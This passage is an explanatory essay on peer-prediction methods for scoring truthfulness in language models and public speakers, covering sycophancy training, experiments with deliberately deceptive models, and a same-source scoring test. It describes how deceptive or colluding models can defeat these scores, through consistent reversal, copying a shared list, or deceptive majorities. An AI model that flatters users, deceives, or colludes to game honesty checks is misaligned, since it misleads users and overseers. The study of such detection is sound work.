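The truth serum can also serve as a training reward. Mytsyk and colleagues used it against sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they seem to want to hear. They had a model answer the same true-or-false question many times and predict what those answers would be, then scored each answer against the rest. The model changed its answer under pressure from a user 23 percent of the time before training and 4 percent afterwards. Its accuracy under pressure rose from 80 to 93 percent, about as much as when they rewarded correct answers directly.

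But all the respondents were copies of one model, so the reward used only information already in that model. The reward can stop a model from switching to the answer a user prefers, but it can't correct errors that all the copies share.

### Using a weak model to make the predictions

Speakers who are asked for predictions as well as answers can lie about both. The slides describe an early idea of rewarding speakers for predicting others well and for being hard to predict themselves. A speaker could exploit this by making honest predictions and answering the actual question at random.

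Qiu and colleagues therefore ask speakers only for their answers and have a separate model make the predictions. In each comparison, the *source* is the speaker whose answer is being scored, the *target* is another speaker, and the *expert* is the model that predicts the target's answer.

1. The expert reads the question, along with three earlier questions and the target's answers to them. It estimates the probability of the answer that the target actually gave.
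2. The expert makes the same estimate again after also reading the source's answers.
3. The source earns log Pr(target's answer given source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer).

If the source's answer raises the expert's estimate from 20 to 50 percent, the source scores log(0.5/0.2), or 0.92. If the answer lowers the estimate from 20 to 10 percent, the source loses 0.69. Every speaker takes a turn as source and as target, and the program adds up the scores.

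In the paper's example, three models answer a legal question about when the best evidence rule does not apply. One, called Eve, gives a deceptive answer about mind-reading specialists. The expert assigned another model's answer a log-probability of −309.0 before reading Eve's answer and −325.4 afterwards, so Eve lost 16.4 points on that comparison. Eve's total for the question was −16.7, while the other two models scored 34.9 and 33.8.

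Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if the speakers and experts share a prior, meaning they start with the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. In this equilibrium, speakers report what they believe and experts report their real probabilities. No other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score, so speakers would no longer gain by agreeing to say "yes" every time.

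The proof uses mutual information, which measures how much one report reveals about another. When everyone is honest, a source's expected score is the mutual information between its answer and the target's. By the data processing inequality, a source can't increase this quantity just by transforming what it knows. Ana can't make her report more informative about Ben's by blurring her findings, reversing them or adding noise.

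People and models don't share a prior, and Qiu and colleagues call this the biggest barrier to using the method. Their second theorem replaces the assumption of a shared prior with a large pool of speakers and experts whose priors all come from the same population. Honesty is then approximately the best policy with high probability, as long as there is a limit to how much participants' beliefs differ. For example, it would be enough if everyone gave every option at least a 1 percent chance. Halving the possible gain from lying takes roughly four times as many participants.

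### What happened with deceptive models

To test the score as a training signal, Qiu and colleagues first trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy from the original 50.80 percent. They then tried to repair the model using 120,000 pairs of answers, each with one high and one low peer-prediction score. The only expert had 0.135 billion parameters, about a sixtieth the size of the model being trained.

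| Length of deceptive training | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy after repair | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 steps | 43.10% | 47.70% | 60% |
| 5,000 steps | 37.45% | 44.08% | 50% |
| 7,000 steps | 34.24% | 43.23% | 54% |

Qiu and colleagues say this recovered most of the lost truthfulness, though by the end of training it had recovered only slightly more than half. It still did better than asking a language model to grade the answers, even when that model had seven billion parameters.

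They consider this evidence that peer prediction withstands optimization pressure, but the test was fairly mild. They scored the answers in advance and trained the model on fixed pairs, so it could not try new answers and see which scored well. That kind of repeated trial and error caused most of the damage in the experiments on rewording and on truthfulness rewards.

The second set of experiments tested evaluation alone. The researchers told some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to give false but convincing answers, then measured how well each method's scores identified the honest copies. Ordinary judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction worked better as the size gap grew, and still worked when the speakers were over 100 times larger than the expert.

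Surprisingly, a weaker expert does better. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror and the source to an informant. A juror who can't work out the answer alone relies heavily on the testimony, so a good informant helps a lot and a deceptive one does a lot of harm. This makes the two easier to tell apart than when the juror hardly needs the informant.

The same pattern means a strong expert can be a bad choice. In another test, with speakers of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the researchers measured the correlation between each method's scores and whether answers were correct.

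| Size of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to get higher peer-prediction scores than right ones. All the correlations between score and correctness are low partly because each answer is either right or wrong while the scores vary continuously, but that can't explain why the correlation turned negative here. Qiu and colleagues suggest trying several experts on a few questions with known answers and keeping the best. This is sensible, but it means the method still needs some ground truth.

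The correlation between average score and average accuracy also depended on the subject. It was about 0.8 for mathematics and biology, 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the starting beliefs of people and models differ more outside science. If so, political claims are probably among the harder cases.

### Asking whether two reports share a source

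Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, also rely on the data processing inequality, but their method doesn't need a model's internal probabilities. They give a language model two texts and ask whether both seem to describe the same source, such as the same news article. Some pairs really do, and others come from different sources. The score is

share of same-source pairs recognized + share of different-source pairs recognized − 1.

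A model that guesses at random scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The score is a lower bound on total-variation mutual information, which measures how much the pattern of paired reports differs from what we would see if the two speakers' reports were unrelated.

The researchers tested the method on translations, summaries and reviews of scientific papers. For each text, a model produced about 30 versions, some faithful and others lazy, misleading or deliberately false. The researchers used AUC to measure how often a pair of faithful versions scored higher than a pair with one faithful and one bad version. The same-source score had an average AUC of 0.73 over the ten datasets, compared with 0.66 for a judge that could read the original.

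They then changed how summaries of Reddit stories were written without changing their meaning. GPT-4o-mini answered both the same-source question and the judge's question about quality.

| Change to the summaries | Same-source score (AUC) | Judge with the original | Judge without the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.772 | 0.655 | – |
| Irregular capital letters | 0.707 | 0.598 | 0.456 |
| Added formatting tags | 0.745 | 0.667 | 0.498 |
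| Added padding | 0.759 | 0.649 | 0.505 |
| Inserted markers | 0.714 | 0.536 | 0.500 |

The same-source score stayed above 0.70, while the judge that saw the original scored between 0.54 and 0.67. Most of that gap was there from the start. Formatting tags and padding hardly affected the judge that saw the original, and only the inserted markers lowered its score much more than they lowered the same-source score. The judge that didn't see the original performed at chance.

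These changes were also fixed in advance. Robertson and Koyejo did not test a speaker who tries to maximize overlap with other people's text, and they say such a speaker could raise the score while making its own text less useful.

### Why an informative report can still be false

A small example shows exactly what this score measures. Two speakers report on a series of fair coin tosses, and each is right 90 percent of the time. They agree on 82 percent of tosses, so they both say "heads" 41 percent of the time, both say "tails" 41 percent of the time, and give each of the two mixed results 9 percent of the time. If their reports were unrelated, all four combinations would have a probability of 25 percent. Total-variation mutual information is half the sum of the differences:

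½ × (0.16 + 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.16) = 0.32.

The table gives the same calculation for other strategies.

| What the speakers do | How often they agree | Score | How often the second speaker is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report what they believe | 82% | 0.32 | 90% |
| The second answers at random half the time | 66% | 0.16 | 70% |
| The second always says the opposite of what it believes | 18% | 0.32 | 10% |
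| Both always say the opposite | 82% | 0.32 | 10% |
| Both always say "heads" | 100% | 0 | 50% |
| Both take their answers from the same random list | 100% | 0.50 | 50% |

The score penalizes lazy reporting. Random answers cut it in half, and a pair who always say "heads" score zero, even though they always agree. But a consistent liar gets the full score, because anyone who knows about the lying can reverse the reports and recover the truth. The data processing inequality allows this, since reversing a report destroys no information.

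Something else must therefore establish whether the reports are truthful or reversed. One option is to commit in advance to a rule that rewards agreement. *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026) gives an example in which two workers report coin flips perfectly and each earn 1.25. If one worker starts reversing its reports, the payment falls to 0.75 under a fixed rule but stays at 1.25 if the designers keep refitting the rule to the latest reports. Here too, retraining on speakers' current behavior removes their reason to be honest.

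A fixed rule still can't detect two speakers who both reverse their reports, since they agree as often as two honest ones. To catch them, the designers need a few questions with known answers. An honest speaker who is right 90 percent of the time has a 99 percent chance of getting most of five such questions right, while one who always reverses will almost always get most of them wrong. The speakers mustn't know which questions these are, or they could answer those honestly and lie about the rest.

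Real texts can mislead without reversing anything, because a report can contain a serious falsehood and still keep enough detail to identify its source. When Robertson and Koyejo's model added hints of a conspiracy to summaries of news articles, the summaries' average same-source score was 0.62, only slightly below the 0.64 for summaries written by people. Changing the facts in an article lowered the score more, to 0.37. But reviews that misreported a scientific paper's results scored 0.89, higher than the real reviewers' 0.82 and nearly as high as the faithful AI reviews' 0.90.

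Ordinary judges also did badly on some of these texts. One judge with access to the news article gave the conspiracy summaries a score of 0.70 and the human-written ones 0.23. Robertson and Koyejo recommend using their score alongside other checks, because it measures information shared with peers, "not correctness".

### Coordination and shared errors

The last row of the coin table shows the most serious failure. Two speakers who ignore the coin and copy from a shared list score 0.50, more than two honest speakers who are usually right. The data processing inequality doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to speakers who transform what they know separately, without a shared signal to coordinate on.

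Robertson and Koyejo's experiments show a mild version of this. All four surface changes raised the average same-source score, by 0.03 to 0.11, because they gave unrelated texts something in common. Capping the score, as total variation does, keeps such inflation small but doesn't stop it from changing the ranking. Robertson and Koyejo suggest adding task-specific limits or other quality checks.

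Qiu and colleagues tested what happens when several of four speakers deceive. With a seven-billion-parameter expert, the deceivers outscored the honest speakers whenever they made up at least half the group. With a much smaller expert of 0.36 billion parameters, the honest speakers still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were. The researchers mainly propose making the group large and diverse, so that fewer speakers can coordinate. In their slides, they admit that this is "more like heuristics than robust solutions".

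Speakers can make the same mistake without coordinating. If both coin reporters rely on one website that is right 60 percent of the time, they also score 0.50, which is higher than the score of two independent investigators who are each right 90 percent of the time. Language models trained on similar data also tend to make the same mistakes, as the panels of judges with few effective votes showed.

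Qiu and colleagues repeated their tests with models from different families, and separately with equal numbers of honest and deceptive speakers, to check that their method wasn't just rewarding similarity. Smaller experts again did better. They also found the same trend with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without being told to deceive. But these tests don't rule out a misconception that all the honest models share. In that case, a model that knew the truth would have trouble predicting the others' answers from its own, or helping an expert do so.

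The Bayesian truth serum can sometimes identify the right answer when only a minority gives it, as it did with the circles. This works only if some respondents know the right answer and know that most people will get it wrong. If nobody has noticed the misconception, the wrong answer will be about as common as everyone predicts.

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* tries to reduce shared errors by using evaluators built on different base models and scoring them on mutual information. It reports large gains in factual accuracy. But different base models may have learned from many of the same web pages.

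### Speakers with nobody to compare

Suppose a Norvale police clerk alone knows that officers have been recording assaults as minor disputes. The clerk's report is true and important, but it earns no reward because it doesn't help anyone predict what other people will say. Qiu and colleagues recognize this problem in their slides and again suggest using a large and varied group, so that nobody can be sure of being the only one who knows something. This may not help with the clerk, who will probably know that nobody else has the information.

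Robertson proposes a way to score a single AI model with no peers by running it repeatedly. In the simpler of two versions, the designers ask the model the same question in two separate runs. If the answers don't match, the model loses a point. If they do, the designers ask other questions at random until an answer matches the first one, and the model earns points equal to the number of tries minus one. The model therefore earns the most for an answer it gives consistently to this question but rarely to others.

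When this method is applied to a single coin reporter, one who is right 90 percent of the time earns 0.64 on average, and the designers need fewer than four answers per toss. A reporter who always says "heads" earns exactly 0, because the first other toss produces a match. One who answers at random also averages 0. But if the 90 percent reporter reversed every answer, they would still earn 0.64, and a model that repeats the same misconception every time would do well too.

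The method also requires the runs to be independent and to follow the same strategy. Developers can arrange this for an AI model by starting each session without any memory of the last one, but a mayor will remember yesterday's answer and repeat it.

### Politicians, companies and outside motives

Nearly all of these theorems assume that speakers care only about the score. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) notes that even research on honest reporting in scientific peer review has mostly considered reviewers with no interest in any particular outcome. Politicians and companies nearly always have such an interest.

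As with confidence scores, speakers benefit from lying when the votes or sales it brings outweigh the loss in score. With Ana and Ben's numbers, that loss averages 0.41 points. A platform could make the loss matter more by tying a speaker's reach to the score, but doing so would also give speakers more reason to coordinate.

Public speakers also hear one another, and parties send their members the same talking points. Ten members of the mayor's party who repeat one line are closer to the shared list in the coin example than to ten independent witnesses. Restricting the comparison to opponents doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a newspaper asks the mayor and the challenger many yes-or-no questions, and the answer that helps the mayor is "yes" half the time. If each candidate always gives the answer that helps their own campaign, they disagree every time. Total-variation mutual information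 is then 0.50, the highest possible score for two answers, although neither candidate has revealed anything about the truth. A fixed rule that rewards agreement would give them a bad score, but it would give the same bad score to an honest candidate whose opponent always lied.

The experiments also used sets of comparable questions, so an expert could see how each model had answered before. But a mayor's claim about the 500 officers may have no close equivalent. If the newspaper asked only that question, it couldn't tell an informative speaker from one who says "yes" to everything.

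The results apply better to people and models with little at stake in the answer. The newspaper could leave the mayor out of the scoring and privately send a dozen criminologists questions about policing in different cities, including some that official records have already settled. It could score their answers against one another, use the settled questions to check whether the reports tend to be right or wrong, and then compare the mayor's claim with the best-scoring criminologists' answers about Norvale. The mayor could still influence the result by funding some of the criminologists, but not by rewording the claim.
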